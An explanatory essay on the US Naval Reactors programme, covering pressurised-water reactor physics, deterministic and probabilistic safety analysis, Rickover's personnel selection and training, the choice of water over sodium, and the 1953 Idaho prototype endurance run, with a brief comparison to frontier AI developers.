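# The US Naval Reactors programme: safety through organisational discipline, and what it offers frontier AI developers

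## The programme and two ways of arguing that a reactor is safe

Naval Reactors (NR) is the joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy responsible for every nuclear reactor that propels a Navy ship, from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, founded it in 1948 and ran it for more than 33 years. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), as NR is formally known, reports more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident.

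Rickover's engineers sent a new kind of machine to sea before anyone had accident statistics for it or an accepted way of estimating how often it would fail, so they had to argue for its safety on other grounds. Those grounds are easier to judge with some idea of what can go wrong inside a reactor.

### How a pressurised-water reactor works

US naval reactors are pressurised-water reactors, fuelled by uranium sealed inside a metal skin called cladding. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. If exactly one neutron from each split goes on to cause another, the chain reaction holds steady, and engineers call the reactor "critical", which is its normal running state. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as hafnium, so the reaction grows when the crew draws them out and dies away when they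 go fully in.

Water carries the heat away through two closed loops. In the primary loop, pumps push water through the core to the steam generators, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. There the heat passes through metal walls into the secondary loop, where water boils into steam that drives the turbines that turn the propeller and make the ship's electricity. The walls also keep radioactivity inside the primary loop. Primary water picks up traces of corroded and worn metal that the core's neutrons have made radioactive, chiefly cobalt-60, as Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender explain in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026), NR's annual environmental report.

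The water also slows neutrons down when they collide with it, and slower neutrons split uranium more readily. Hot water is less dense than cool water and slows fewer neutrons, so a reactor of this type tends to lose power as its coolant heats up and gain power as it cools. This is a large part of what the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program means when it calls its reactors "inherently stable" and able to handle changes in load without immediate action by an operator.

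A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms, called fission products, are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power. It falls to a little over 1 percent within an hour and to about half a percent after a day, which is still enough to melt uncooled fuel in a large reactor.

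An accident can therefore happen in two ways. The reactor's power can rise too high, for instance because a control rod comes out too far or too quickly, so that the chain reaction produces heat faster than the water can remove it. Or the reactor can get too little cooling, because pumps stop, a pipe breaks, or the steam generators run dry. Driving the rods in prevents the first kind of accident but not the second, because decay heat continues even with the rods in.

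Either way, the fuel overheats. A reactor accident is an event that damages the core or releases significant radioactivity from it. According to Mueller and colleagues, radioactive material could escape from a naval reactor only if the fuel elements melted and the welded steel boundary around the primary system also ruptured. Engineers use the term defence in depth for having several separate barriers, so that no single failure leads to a release.

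A warship's crew live a few steps from the reactor and depend on it for air, fresh water, heat and propulsion. Operators of a power station on land can shut down whenever they are in doubt and lose only some electricity, but a submarine that shuts down its reactor while deep under water loses most of its ability to get back to the surface. A naval plant therefore has to keep running as well as be safe, so a safety argument that relies on switching the reactor off at the first sign of trouble is weaker at sea than on land.

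### From Oak Ridge to the present fleet

In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover, then a captain, and a few other officers and civilians to the wartime atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. Physicists understood the theory of nuclear power, but nobody had the materials, components or manufacturing methods for a plant that would fit in a ship. The group became the core of the team behind the first prototype and the first nuclear submarine, according to a submarine officer who knew the group at the time and wrote the foreword to Duncan's officially authorised history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990).

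The Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch on 4 August 1948 and put Rickover in charge. The following year he also took a post in the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled all nuclear work in the United States, and so directed both the Navy's and the Commission's halves of the project. In August 1949 the Chief of Naval Operations set a deadline of January 1955 for having a submarine plant ready for sea.

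Westinghouse built the first plant, known as S1W, in the Idaho desert, inside a section of submarine hull. It was a prototype, a full-scale working reactor on land used to prove the design and train crews. It reached criticality on 30 March 1953 and full power on 25 June. The submarine was well advanced by then, because the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut had begun work on USS *Nautilus* in August 1951, about nineteen months before the prototype first ran. *Nautilus* got under way on nuclear power on 17 January 1955, in the month the Navy had set more than five years earlier. A second submarine, cooled by liquid sodium, followed in 1957. After trying both coolants, NR chose water for everything it built later.

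Also in 1957, a reactor that NR had developed began supplying electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes Shippingport as the first full-scale nuclear station built solely to make electricity. Britain's Calder Hall had started up a year earlier, but it also made plutonium for weapons. Most later commercial stations descend from the Shippingport design. NR also counts Shippingport's "safeguards report" as the first for a nuclear power station. It was an early form of the written safety analyses that regulators now require.

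Rickover's tenure ended on 31 January 1982, when he was 82. He left "only when forced to do so", according to *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026), a tribute by the official who now heads the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. The foreword to Duncan attributes his removal to a Secretary of the Navy half his age. Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over the next day, and a presidential order of the same date set out the office's responsibilities, which Congress later made law.

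NR has had eight directors in 78 years. The current director, Admiral William Houston, took over from Admiral Frank Caldwell on 10 January 2024, as Randall reported in *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (2024). At the end of 2024 the office had 97 reactors in operation. A year later, the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and 3 moored ships that serve as training plants, according to Mueller and colleagues. NR's two research laboratories together employ nearly 8,000 people, and the six shipyards that build and service the ships employ about 70,000. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress for $2.346 billion for its share of the work.

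Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee in April that the Energy Department had finished removing the Idaho prototype and had handed the site back to NR.

### Two pumps, two arguments

Suppose a reactor needs one working pump to remove its decay heat, and the designer installs two, a main pump and a backup. Engineers can assess how safe this arrangement is in two ways.

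The older way is deterministic analysis, which starts from a fixed list of failures, such as a pump stopping, a pipe breaking, a control rod slipping out or the electricity failing. The engineer assumes that each failure has happened, usually with the plant already in an unfavourable state, and calculates the resulting temperatures and pressures. The design passes if these stay below the limits of the fuel and pipework, and the margin is the difference between the calculated values and those limits. The analysis does not take into account how likely each failure is. A common rule of this kind requires the plant to survive the loss of any one safety component. The two pumps meet this rule if the backup can keep the core cool when the main pump fails, and the main pump can do so when the backup fails.

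Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen, by combining the failure rates of parts and people. Say that each pump fails once in every 100 times the plant calls on it. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Real pumps often have something to do with each other. They may share a power cable, or come from the same bad batch of bearings, or have passed through the hands of the same fitter, who reassembled both of them wrongly on the same afternoon. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause of this sort, one that disables both at once. That alone stops both pumps once in 1,000 demands. The other nine-tenths of the failures are still independent, and they add a little:

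1/1,000 + (9/1,000 × 9/1,000) = 0.001081,

or about once in 925 demands. For practical purposes that is once in 1,000, roughly ten times worse than the first answer, and the shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of it. From the crew's side the difference is starker. A sailor who finds one pump dead has a 1 percent chance of finding the other dead too if the failures are independent, and nearly 11 percent if they are not.

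If the plant needs these pumps once in ten years, it loses cooling about once in 100,000 years if the pumps fail independently, and about once in 10,000 years if a shared cause can disable both. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every other sequence of failures that could damage the core, then adds up the results. The calculations can also guide the design. A third identical pump would lower the probability of losing all the pumps to one in a million if they fail independently, but the probability would stay at about one in 1,000 if the shared cause disables all three. A different make of pump with its own power supply would be a better addition.

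The two-pump plant satisfies the deterministic rule in both cases, because the rule requires only that the plant survive the loss of either pump. The rule therefore does not account for the factor of ten. This is a weakness, and a designer who works by such rules has to compensate in other ways, such as keeping the pumps in separate compartments or having different people maintain them.

PRA needs data to provide its extra information. The "once in 100" and the "tenth" in the example are made up, but a real assessment would have to estimate them from evidence. A single plant that tested its pumps every week would need about nineteen years to record a thousand demands. At the rates assumed here, it would have seen one shared failure on average by then, which is too few to tell whether the true share was a tenth, a third or a thirtieth. A fleet of similar plants with good records can collect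 enough data much sooner, but the first plant of its kind has no such records to draw on.

Neither method deals with a failure that nobody has thought of, because it will be missing from both the deterministic list and the probabilistic sum. Deterministic practice still offers crude protection, since a plant with wide margins against the listed failures will often survive unlisted ones, though nobody can say how often.

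The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's published list of technical achievements fits the deterministic pattern of starting from an assumed failure. It includes a system that keeps the core undamaged when parts of its cooling fail, and methods for predicting how reactors behave in accident scenarios.

### When PRA arrived

In the 1950s hardly anyone could make the second kind of argument. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory studied for the Atomic Energy Commission what damage a severe accident at a power station could cause. It could estimate the damage, but had only expert opinion on how likely such an accident was. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree, one of the main tools of PRA, in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it.

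PRA was first applied to reactors as a complete method in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The team analysed two commercial power stations and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. A 1978 review for the same commission approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. When the study appeared, *Nautilus* had already been at sea for twenty years. The early naval reactors had run safely without a calculation of this kind. Rickover relied on physics, margins, full-scale tests and the people he picked to run the plants.

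Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published safety frameworks, which are company policies on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. People compare these developers with NR because they too are putting a new and possibly dangerous technology into service before anyone has a long accident record or an accepted way of calculating the risk.

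## How people were chosen, trained and examined

In May 1979, eight weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, a House subcommittee asked Rickover to explain his approach to nuclear safety. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) covers design and management fairly briefly, then describes, over 84 of its 112 pages, how he chose, taught and examined the people who ran his reactors. Hendrie (1979), the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote to thank him and singled out the part on operator training as interesting and helpful. When NASA (2003) studied NR for lessons on human space flight safety, it still referred readers to Rickover's testimony for a summary of the training.

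### Getting in

The first nuclear submarines drew their officers from men who had already served at sea. Rickover did not think this was the best way, but he had no other source. From 1960 he also took top graduates straight from the Naval Academy and the Navy's other officer programmes, and by 1979 more than 95 percent of the officers entering nuclear training came directly from the Academy or a civilian college. *Naval Reactors (NR)* sums up the policy as "get 'em young and train 'em right". The paper is by Krahn, a former NR engineer who thought the Energy Department could learn from the office's personnel practices.

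The Navy's personnel bureau, with NR's advice, first checked an applicant's college grades and whether he had taken enough mathematics and science. Those who passed travelled to Washington, where two or three senior members of Rickover's staff each interviewed them separately. Krahn describes these interviews as largely technical. A candidate might have to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, and then talk about world affairs or his hobbies. The interviewers came from different divisions of the office, so that they would not all look for the same things. They most valued intelligence, forcefulness and common sense.

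Rickover held the last interview and made the decision. These interviews became notorious in the Navy, and former candidates described sitting on a chair with shortened front legs, or waiting in a closet after a bad answer. Rickover's successors kept the final interview. According to NASA, the director in 2003, Admiral Frank Bowman, still interviewed every officer candidate himself and decided whom to accept.

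Enlisted sailors, who operate and maintain most of the equipment, did not go through these interviews. They needed a high-school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra, and good scores on aptitude tests in mathematics and science. A serious criminal offence ruled them out, and a string of traffic violations could too, because Rickover took it as a sign of recklessness or disregard for authority. Anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy lost his nuclear job for good. As the programme grew and more enlisted trainees failed, NR raised the academic requirements for entry.

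### Six months in the classroom

Training began at Nuclear Power School, then in Orlando, Florida. The course lasted six months and included about 700 hours of teaching. Officers studied mathematics, physics, heat transfer, electrical engineering, chemistry, materials and reactor behaviour, some of it at graduate level. Enlisted students studied much of the same material at undergraduate level. Rickover wanted operators to understand the reason for each step in a procedure, because a submarine crew keeping radio silence cannot call an engineer for advice.

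Students had a quiz every week, a two-hour examination about every ten days, and a four-hour examination at the end. They wrote essays and definitions and worked through calculations, with no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, which made it harder to pass on memory alone. Two instructors wrote and reviewed each paper, and another sat it as a trial. Four more people then had to approve it, including the school's commanding officer and a scientist from Bettis, one of NR's two laboratories.

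The instructors took examinations too. A new instructor spent about three months preparing. In that time he took the course he would teach and passed oral examinations on it. After that he sat a written examination every year, and senior staff regularly watched him teach.

Students with below-average marks had to sign in whenever they studied, so that their advisers could compare hours with results. If a student kept failing, a board questioned him and recommended probation or dismissal. No officer left the school without Rickover's personal approval. Krahn points out that this kept Rickover informed about whether the student or the selection system had failed.

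### Six months on a working reactor

Students spent the second half of the year at a prototype plant, of which NR had eight in 1979. For the first five weeks there they worked twelve-hour days, mostly in lectures, but they also climbed into the hull and followed the pipes and cables by hand. Later they had to draw the systems from memory. By the end, each student had spent about four hours learning and answering questions on each of about 60 systems.

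The students then began standing watches, which are shifts at a particular station in the plant. An instructor remained responsible for the station while the student did the work. Before the student started a pump, for instance, the instructor would ask him what each step in the procedure was for and what would happen if he skipped it. The instructor graded every watch, and a failed watch did not count.

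Officers trained to be engineering officer of the watch, the person in charge of the propulsion plant during a shift. They needed at least ten satisfactory watches in that role and also worked at the enlisted stations. At one prototype, they stood at least 180 hours of training watches and spent 70 percent of that time doing the jobs of the people they would later supervise.

To qualify, an officer had to pass three final tests:

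- **A watch in front of three examiners.** Each graded it separately, and all three had to pass him.
- **An eight-hour written examination.** The enlisted version took four hours.
- **An oral examination, usually of two to three hours.** There were four examiners, and a failing grade from any of them in any subject failed the student.

By this stage a student had collected about 1,000 signatures from instructors in 26 weeks, or nearly 40 a week, each for a piece of knowledge or a task he had demonstrated. At most of the prototypes a contractor ran the plant, and the contractor's plant manager was responsible for its safety. That manager had a good reason not to pass students out of kindness, because once he agreed that a student had qualified, the student ran a station on his reactor without an instructor until the student's class graduated.

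Rickover refused to replace this half-year with a simulator. He argued that on a simulator, the instructor resets the switch after a mistake and the trainee learns that mistakes have no consequences. But nobody can let a student practise a severe accident on a real reactor. Rickover's students spent about 65 hours talking with an instructor through the procedures for emergencies and operations that did not come up on watch. A simulator would have let them rehearse some of these.

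Even after the selection described above, about 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted trainees failed academically during the year, according to Rickover's figures for 1979. Krahn, writing before 2003, put the overall failure rate at roughly 10 percent. Enlisted trainees who failed could still go to conventional ships, because they had first trained in an ordinary trade, such as electrician or machinist. By May 1979 about 7,000 officers and 40,000 enlisted operators had come through the programme. According to NASA, the total was more than 107,000 by 2003, and the schools were taking about 3,000 students a year.

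### Examinations at sea

A graduate who joined a ship had to qualify again on its plant, with more study, training watches, and written and oral examinations. New officers usually took three to six months to become engineering officer of the watch. Lectures and drills continued after that, and operators had to requalify every two years. Someone who returned from a shore job took an examination to find out how much he needed to relearn.

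About once a year, the ship's whole engineering department also takes the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. A board of experienced nuclear officers inspects the records, questions the crew, and watches them run the plant and respond to simulated emergencies. This tests how people work together, which individual qualification cannot do. It also relies less on written answers, which matters because sailors have sometimes cheated on written examinations. The Chief of Naval Operations set up the examining boards, so the examiners did not work for the ship's captain. Rickover read the inspection results.

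Officers faced harder examinations as they advanced. An officer who wanted to head a ship's engineering department took written and oral examinations at NR headquarters. A future captain of a nuclear ship spent three months there, learning reactor design, metallurgy, welding and chemistry from NR's senior engineers, and the director decided whether he had passed. Each stage had time limits. An officer who missed them left the programme and could not come back, according to Krahn.

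The captain therefore understood the reactor in some depth. A captain has to decide in an emergency how hard to push the plant, and if he did not understand its limits, he would have to rely on his engineer's judgement.

### The engineers at headquarters

NR's headquarters engineers approve reactor designs and write the rules that operators follow, but do not operate reactors themselves. The office chose them in much the same way. Krahn reports that officers who wanted to work there had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school. Three senior people and then the director interviewed each candidate.

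A new engineer spent his first months at headquarters, where senior staff taught an introductory course with homework and tests. After six to twelve months he went to the Bettis Reactor Engineering School for six months of graduate-level nuclear engineering, taught largely by laboratory staff. For the final project, students designed a naval reactor to a performance specification, doing the mechanical design, the heat and flow calculations and the safety analysis. They had to show, for example, that the reactor would shut down safely with one control rod stuck out of the core. Every engineer had therefore applied the deterministic method to a single assumed failure before he could approve anyone else's calculations. He then spent three weeks on shift work at a prototype and two weeks in a shipyard.

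Engineers committed to five years. According to NASA, NR then offered the best of them permanent places as naval officers or civil servants. An important step was signature authority, the right to approve a proposal on NR's behalf. It came in several levels, and engineers earned it by showing senior colleagues that they understood what their decisions would mean for the fleet.

By the 1960s NR had largely stopped hiring experienced people from outside. Rickover had recruited his first staff from other parts of the Navy and from other government technology projects, with mixed results, and had let some of them go. Training its own staff gave the office people who shared a technical language and high standards, and who tended to stay. In 1979 about a quarter of the headquarters engineers had been in the programme for more than 20 years.

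A weakness of the policy is that engineers who learned the same methods from the same teachers are more likely to miss the same errors. NR partly made up for this by studying other people's accidents. By May 2003, its Knolls laboratory had given a three-hour seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger 143 times, to more than 5,000 people. NR also taught the lessons of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and SL-1, an Army reactor.

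### Rickover's reasons

Rickover set out his general views on management in September 1979, in the first issue of a magazine for federal managers. Yang, in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, reprinted the article in 2025. Rickover began by saying that nobody could learn management from an article, and then gave nine principles:

1. **Ownership.** People should treat a job as their own and expect to stay in it.
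2. **Responsibility.** One identifiable person should answer for the whole of a piece of work.
3. **Attention to detail.** If the boss ignores the details, everyone below will too.
4. **Priorities.** Managers should decide what deserves their time, and not let trivia decide for them.
5. **Knowing what is going on.** Managers need regular, direct reports of problems in plain English.
6. **Hard work.** People will not put in more effort than their manager does.
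7. **Checking up.** Someone independent should check everyone's work, because even dedicated people make mistakes.
8. **Formality.** Written records let people find out years later why someone made a decision.
9. **Facing the facts.** Managers should make painful changes when the evidence calls for them, whatever the cost or delay.

Rickover objected to the Navy's practice of moving its engineering officers to a new post every three or four years, which was meant to give them experience of design, maintenance and buying ships. He thought this was too little time to master nuclear work and gave officers the wrong incentives. An officer who expects to leave in two years has little reason to fix a problem that will appear in ten, and if something goes wrong after he arrives, he can blame his predecessor. His staff can see that he will leave soon, and they stop caring as well.

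There are reasonable arguments for rotation. It spreads knowledge, brings in new perspectives and keeps an organisation from depending too heavily on one person. Rickover, however, stayed for more than 33 years.

Rickover repeatedly won extensions for the officers who worked for him, but the Navy's promotion boards expected a variety of posts. Krahn says that staying at NR "doomed" these officers' chances of promotion. Some resigned and continued the same work as civilians, and others left. Rickover's own career nearly ended in 1953, with *Nautilus* still under construction, when fellow engineering officers tried to force him to retire by not promoting him. The Senate then held up the Navy's whole list of new admirals until the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special selection board, according to the foreword of the history published by the Department of Energy.

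Ships' crews, however, stayed with a plant for only two or three years at a time, according to NASA, about as long as the headquarters postings Rickover objected to. For the crews, NR relied on standard training, detailed procedures and fresh qualification on every ship. Continuity came from the engineers at headquarters, who could expect to deal with the results of their decisions for the rest of their careers.

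### Did selection make the reactors safer?

Krahn argues that selection is probably the most important part of NR's personnel system because no amount of training can make up for a badly chosen person. Many senior naval officers pressed Rickover for years to abolish the interviews. They suggested that he publish an academic standard, admit everyone who met it, and let the training year weed out anyone unsuitable.

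Rickover gave the subcommittee two reasons for refusing. The first was that interviewers could spot people who had good grades but would fail the course, and training them wasted money. He thought interviews had become more useful for this since the mid-1960s, because college grades had lost much of their meaning. The second was safety. He said some people could pass any written examination and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor under trying conditions, and he would not accept an officer unless he was personally convinced that the officer could learn to do so.

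The critics had a fair point about arbitrariness. Krahn acknowledges that the interviewers had no formal criteria or set questions. Hiring research has generally found that interviews with set questions and a scoring scheme predict performance better than free-form ones. A harder problem is that NR could not see how the people it turned away would have performed as reactor operators.

To tell whether its interviewers were skilled or lucky, NR would need to know how the candidates they rejected would have done. As an invented example, suppose 100 candidates have good enough grades and 10 of them would be unsafe in charge of a reactor. Skilled interviewers reject 6 of the unsafe candidates and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 67 they accept, 4 are unsafe, or about 6 percent. If the interviewers instead rejected 33 people by drawing lots, on average nearly 7 of the 67 accepted would be unsafe,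 or 10 percent. In both cases the interviewers reject a third of the candidates, and they may feel equally sure of their judgement.

Neither Rickover nor Krahn reports a comparison of this kind. NR could have put some rejected candidates through the school and the prototype at little risk to any ship, since nobody went to sea without passing. It could also have recorded what interviewers thought of the people it accepted, and checked years later whether those the interviewers had doubted did worse.

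The closest thing to evidence is that, according to Krahn, officers failed less often than enlisted trainees, mainly because of the selection and interviews. But the officers also had college degrees, while most of the enlisted trainees had come from high school, and the two groups took different courses. Officers might well have failed less often without any interviews. The failure rates also measure only whether trainees passed a course, which was Rickover's first reason for interviewing, so they are very little evidence about his second.

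Rickover's defenders can reply that wrongly accepting a candidate is much worse than wrongly rejecting one. A good candidate whom NR rejects goes to another part of the Navy, but a bad one it accepts may damage a reactor with a crew on board. This is a good argument for being strict, and it would justify an interview that was only slightly better than chance, but it does not show that NR's interviews were better than chance.

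They can also say that the interview was only the first of many tests. An officer who talked his way past Rickover still had to satisfy several separate examiners at the prototype, then those on his own ship, then a visiting board. I find this persuasive as a defence of the whole system, but it weakens the case for the interview, because the later tests assessed people doing the job. If those tests worked well, they would have caught many of the people the interviews were supposed to keep out.

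Rickover told the subcommittee that each part of his programme depended on all the others, and he did not claim that selection alone had produced safety. He did not present his methods as the only way, but said he knew of no better one. He recalled that an admiral whose conventional ships kept having engineering problems had asked him for one NR procedure for finding faulty equipment. Rickover said the procedure had not solved the admiral's problem.

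## Conservative design and full-scale testing

Some operators would make mistakes however carefully NR chose and trained them, and some equipment would break. Rickover's engineers needed a plant that could withstand both without damage to the core. One of their first decisions was which coolant to use.

### Water or sodium

The candidate coolants were water, helium and liquid metal. Water needs high pressure, and helium was hard to obtain and contain. Liquid metal conducts heat well but would take longer to develop into a safe system, according to Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where NR tested its first reactor. Rickover gave the water-cooled design to Westinghouse and the liquid-metal one to General Electric because he thought competition between companies served the Navy well.

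The programme preferred water as a coolant and kept sodium as the backup. The Atomic Insights blog post *Pressurized Water* points out that steam and chemical plants had given engineers years of experience with pressure vessels and well-developed codes for building them. Sodium stays liquid up to nearly 900 °C at ordinary pressure, so a sodium-cooled reactor can make hotter steam without a thick-walled vessel, and General Electric saw commercial possibilities in it. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in a steam generator only metal walls separate the two. Neutrons also make sodium intensely radioactive, so a crew has to wait days after shutdown before working close to it.

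The sodium plant went into the submarine *Seawolf*. The crew found leaks during full-power tests in August 1956. The builders repaired them, and the ship went to sea in January 1957. Rickover had already told the Atomic Energy Commission in November 1956 that he would replace the reactor with a water-cooled one, according to NR-HA, a website on the programme's history.

Accounts differ on how badly the plant performed afterwards. The Naval Submarine League attributes the conversion, which began in 1959, to a series of debilitating maintenance problems caused by the sodium. The American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium* gives a more favourable account, in which the ship steamed more than 71,000 miles in about two years without anyone entering the reactor compartment. The plant's performance at sea probably mattered little to Rickover's decision, because he made it before the first sea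 trial. By then he knew about the leaks, and *Nautilus* had been running with a water-cooled reactor for almost two years.

*Seawolf* had no reactor accident. Rickover gave up a working plant because he had another that did the same job with less trouble. A less troublesome plant is safer as well as more convenient, because a submarine crew has to repair its own plant, often far from help.

This preference for the familiar had critics at the time. In 1951 Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, gave a study of a reactor for aircraft carriers to a group other than Rickover's. Hewlett and Duncan (1974) report in *Nuclear Navy* that he feared Rickover would enlarge the submarine design without considering alternatives. They were the Commission's own historians, and Rickover gave them free access to his files. Westinghouse looked at six designs and found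 five feasible. Within days Rickover's group recommended a water-cooled reactor, and the Navy and the Commission agreed.

### A full-size reactor in the desert

Engineers normally developed a new kind of reactor in stages. They proved the principle in a small experiment, tested fuel and components in a prototype that was usually less than full size, ran a demonstration plant, and only then built the final reactor. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Rickover dropped this sequence to save time and ordered a full-scale prototype straight away, while the shipyard was building *Nautilus*.

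Testing a full-size plant was a cautious way to gather evidence, because it included the problems of size, heat and cramped spaces that a small experiment can leave out. But building the submarine at the same time was risky, because if the prototype had shown that the design was fundamentally wrong, the Navy would have had a half-built submarine with no engine.

In the Idaho plant, a tank of water surrounded the part of the hull that held the reactor. The inside looked like a real ship, except for some machinery at the after end, which the builders had mocked up in wood. The tight dimensions were part of the test, because a valve that works on an open factory floor may be impossible to reach inside a submarine.

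The operators started the plant slowly in March 1953. As they inched out the control rods, the reactor shut itself down more than once, mostly because of instruments set too finely. When the chain reaction first became self-sustaining, the reactor produced less than a hundredth of a horsepower, enough for measurements of the physics and the shielding. Over the next two months the engineers cut the number of circuits that could trigger an automatic shutdown by three quarters, because a needless shutdown deep under water is itself dangerous.

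On 31 May the reactor drove the turbine for the first time. The operators then raised the power in steps of 5 percent and analysed the whole plant after each step. Radiation levels were well below the calculated levels because the designers had made the shielding calculations conservative.

Rickover made his case for building things during these weeks, in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953), dated 5 June. He blamed much of the confusion about atomic power on a failure to distinguish academic reactors from practical ones. An academic reactor is cheap, light and quick to build, needs almost no development, and exists only as a study. A practical reactor is under construction now. It is late, expensive, heavy and complicated, and requires an immense amount of work on apparently trivial things, especially corrosion. In the text that Power Magazine reprints, he also wrote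 that an academic designer can erase a mistake, while a practical designer has to wear it around his neck.

People usually cite the June 1953 issue of a reactor journal as the source of the memorandum. Nuclear Notes (2006), an industry blog, searched several research libraries' catalogues and was not convinced the citation was right.

Rickover had an interest in making this argument. In April 1953 the Eisenhower administration had shelved his carrier reactor, and officials were deciding what kind of civilian reactor to build in its place. Telling decision-makers to distrust designs on paper helped his case, because he had a working reactor. Still, his own prototype soon illustrated his point about trivial items.

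### The 1953 endurance run

The first plan for full power called for a 48-hour run to collect physics data. The physicists then calculated that 24 hours would be enough. Rickover heard this on his way to Idaho on 25 June and ordered 100 hours instead, because he wanted to test the pumps, valves and turbines as well as the core. Some staff objected, and he overruled them. Someone pinned up a chart of the North Atlantic, and at the end of each four-hour watch the crew marked how far their "ship" had travelled on a 2,500-mile route from Nova Scotia to Ireland. By comparison, an American diesel-electric submarine of 1947 could sustain 10 knots deep under water for about one hour, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970).

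The run went well for sixty hours. Then a tube in a condenser, which turns used steam back into water, began to leak, and the crew detected radiation near it. A steam generator sprang several small leaks. Electrical generators malfunctioned, the instruments that monitor the chain reaction became erratic, and one of the large pumps that push water through the core began making strange noises. The Westinghouse engineers argued about whether to stop. Rickover, who had gone back to Washington, refused every request to shut down and accepted full responsibility.

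Next, the control for one steam generator failed. The generator's water level dropped and the reactor's power began to swing. The argument grew more heated, but the crew cut the power to half, restored the water level and kept going. They reached "Ireland" after 96 hours, some of them at less than full power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*.

Hewlett and Duncan defend the decision to continue. They say the faults were in the steam plant and mechanical equipment, and that those who wanted to stop feared damage to machinery, not an accident. Idaho National Laboratory agrees that the leaks threatened neither the staff nor the public. But the historians' verdict is a little generous, because they also list erratic nuclear instruments and a noisy coolant pump, both of which matter to the reactor.

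A better defence is that the desert was the right place to discover such faults, because the plant's makers were on hand. The risk was political as well as physical, since an accident might have ended the nuclear navy before it had a ship. As it was, Rickover wrote soon afterwards that his engineers were fixing the troublesome valves and controls and building each correction into *Nautilus*.

### How hotter water slows the reactor

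Rickover could run the plant hard partly because a water-cooled reactor corrects small disturbances by itself. The explanation below uses illustrative numbers because NR classifies most of its technical requirements.

Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from steady. At zero, each generation of neutrons is the same size as the last, so the power stays constant. At +0.0006, each generation is about 0.06 percent larger than the one before, so the power rises. Suppose each degree Celsius of warming in the water lowers reactivity by 0.0003, because warmer water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons.

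An operator pulls a control rod out slightly too far and adds 0.0006. The power starts to rise, and the core makes more heat than the steam generators are taking away, so the water warms:

| Rise in water temperature | Reactivity | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | +0.0006 | Rises |
| 1 °C | +0.0003 | Rises more slowly |
| 2 °C | 0 | Stops rising |
| 3 °C | −0.0003 | Falls |

Two degrees of warming cancel the error, since 0.0006 ÷ 0.0003 = 2. The temperature may overshoot at first, but the reactivity then becomes negative, so the power drops and the water cools. The plant settles with its water 2 degrees warmer and its power back at the starting level, which matches the heat that the steam generators remove.

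The same effect lets the reactor follow the throttle. If the captain orders more speed, the turbines draw more steam and the water returns to the core cooler. Each degree of cooling adds 0.0003, and the power climbs until it meets the new demand, even if nobody moves the rods.

The operator also has time to notice the mistake. Most neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but about 0.65 percent come seconds or longer afterwards, from the decay of fission products. While the added reactivity is well below 0.0065, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons to grow, so power rises slowly. With 0.0006 added and no warming, the power would jump by about a tenth and then take more than a minute to double.

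Self-regulation has limits. If a rod shot out and added more than 0.0065 of reactivity, the reaction would no longer depend on the late neutrons, and the power could multiply many times within a second. Colder water also adds reactivity, and a sudden slug 10 degrees colder would add 0.003. Self-regulation has no effect on decay heat. So designers still have to limit how much reactivity a rod can add and how fast, and provide cooling that works after shutdown.

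### Designing for failed parts

In their final design project, NR's trainee engineers apply the rule that the reactor must shut down safely even if one control rod is stuck outside the core. Designers must assume that the stuck rod is the most effective one, and they must check the plant cold as well as hot, because cooling restores the reactivity that heating removed.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that inserting all the rods into a hot, running reactor reduces reactivity by 0.09. The plant then cools by 200 degrees, which adds 200 × 0.0003 = 0.06 if the coefficient stays constant. The reactivity is now −0.03. If the most effective rod, worth 0.02, is stuck outside, the reactivity is −0.01 and the reactor still stays off.

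With weaker rods that reduce reactivity by only 0.07 in total, the reactor also stays off when every rod works, with reactivity at −0.01. But with the most effective rod stuck, reactivity reaches zero after about 167 degrees of cooling, and the chain reaction restarts in a plant its crew thought they had shut down. The rule exists to exclude such a design, and it would also have excluded the Army's SL-1 reactor, where a single rod could start the reaction.

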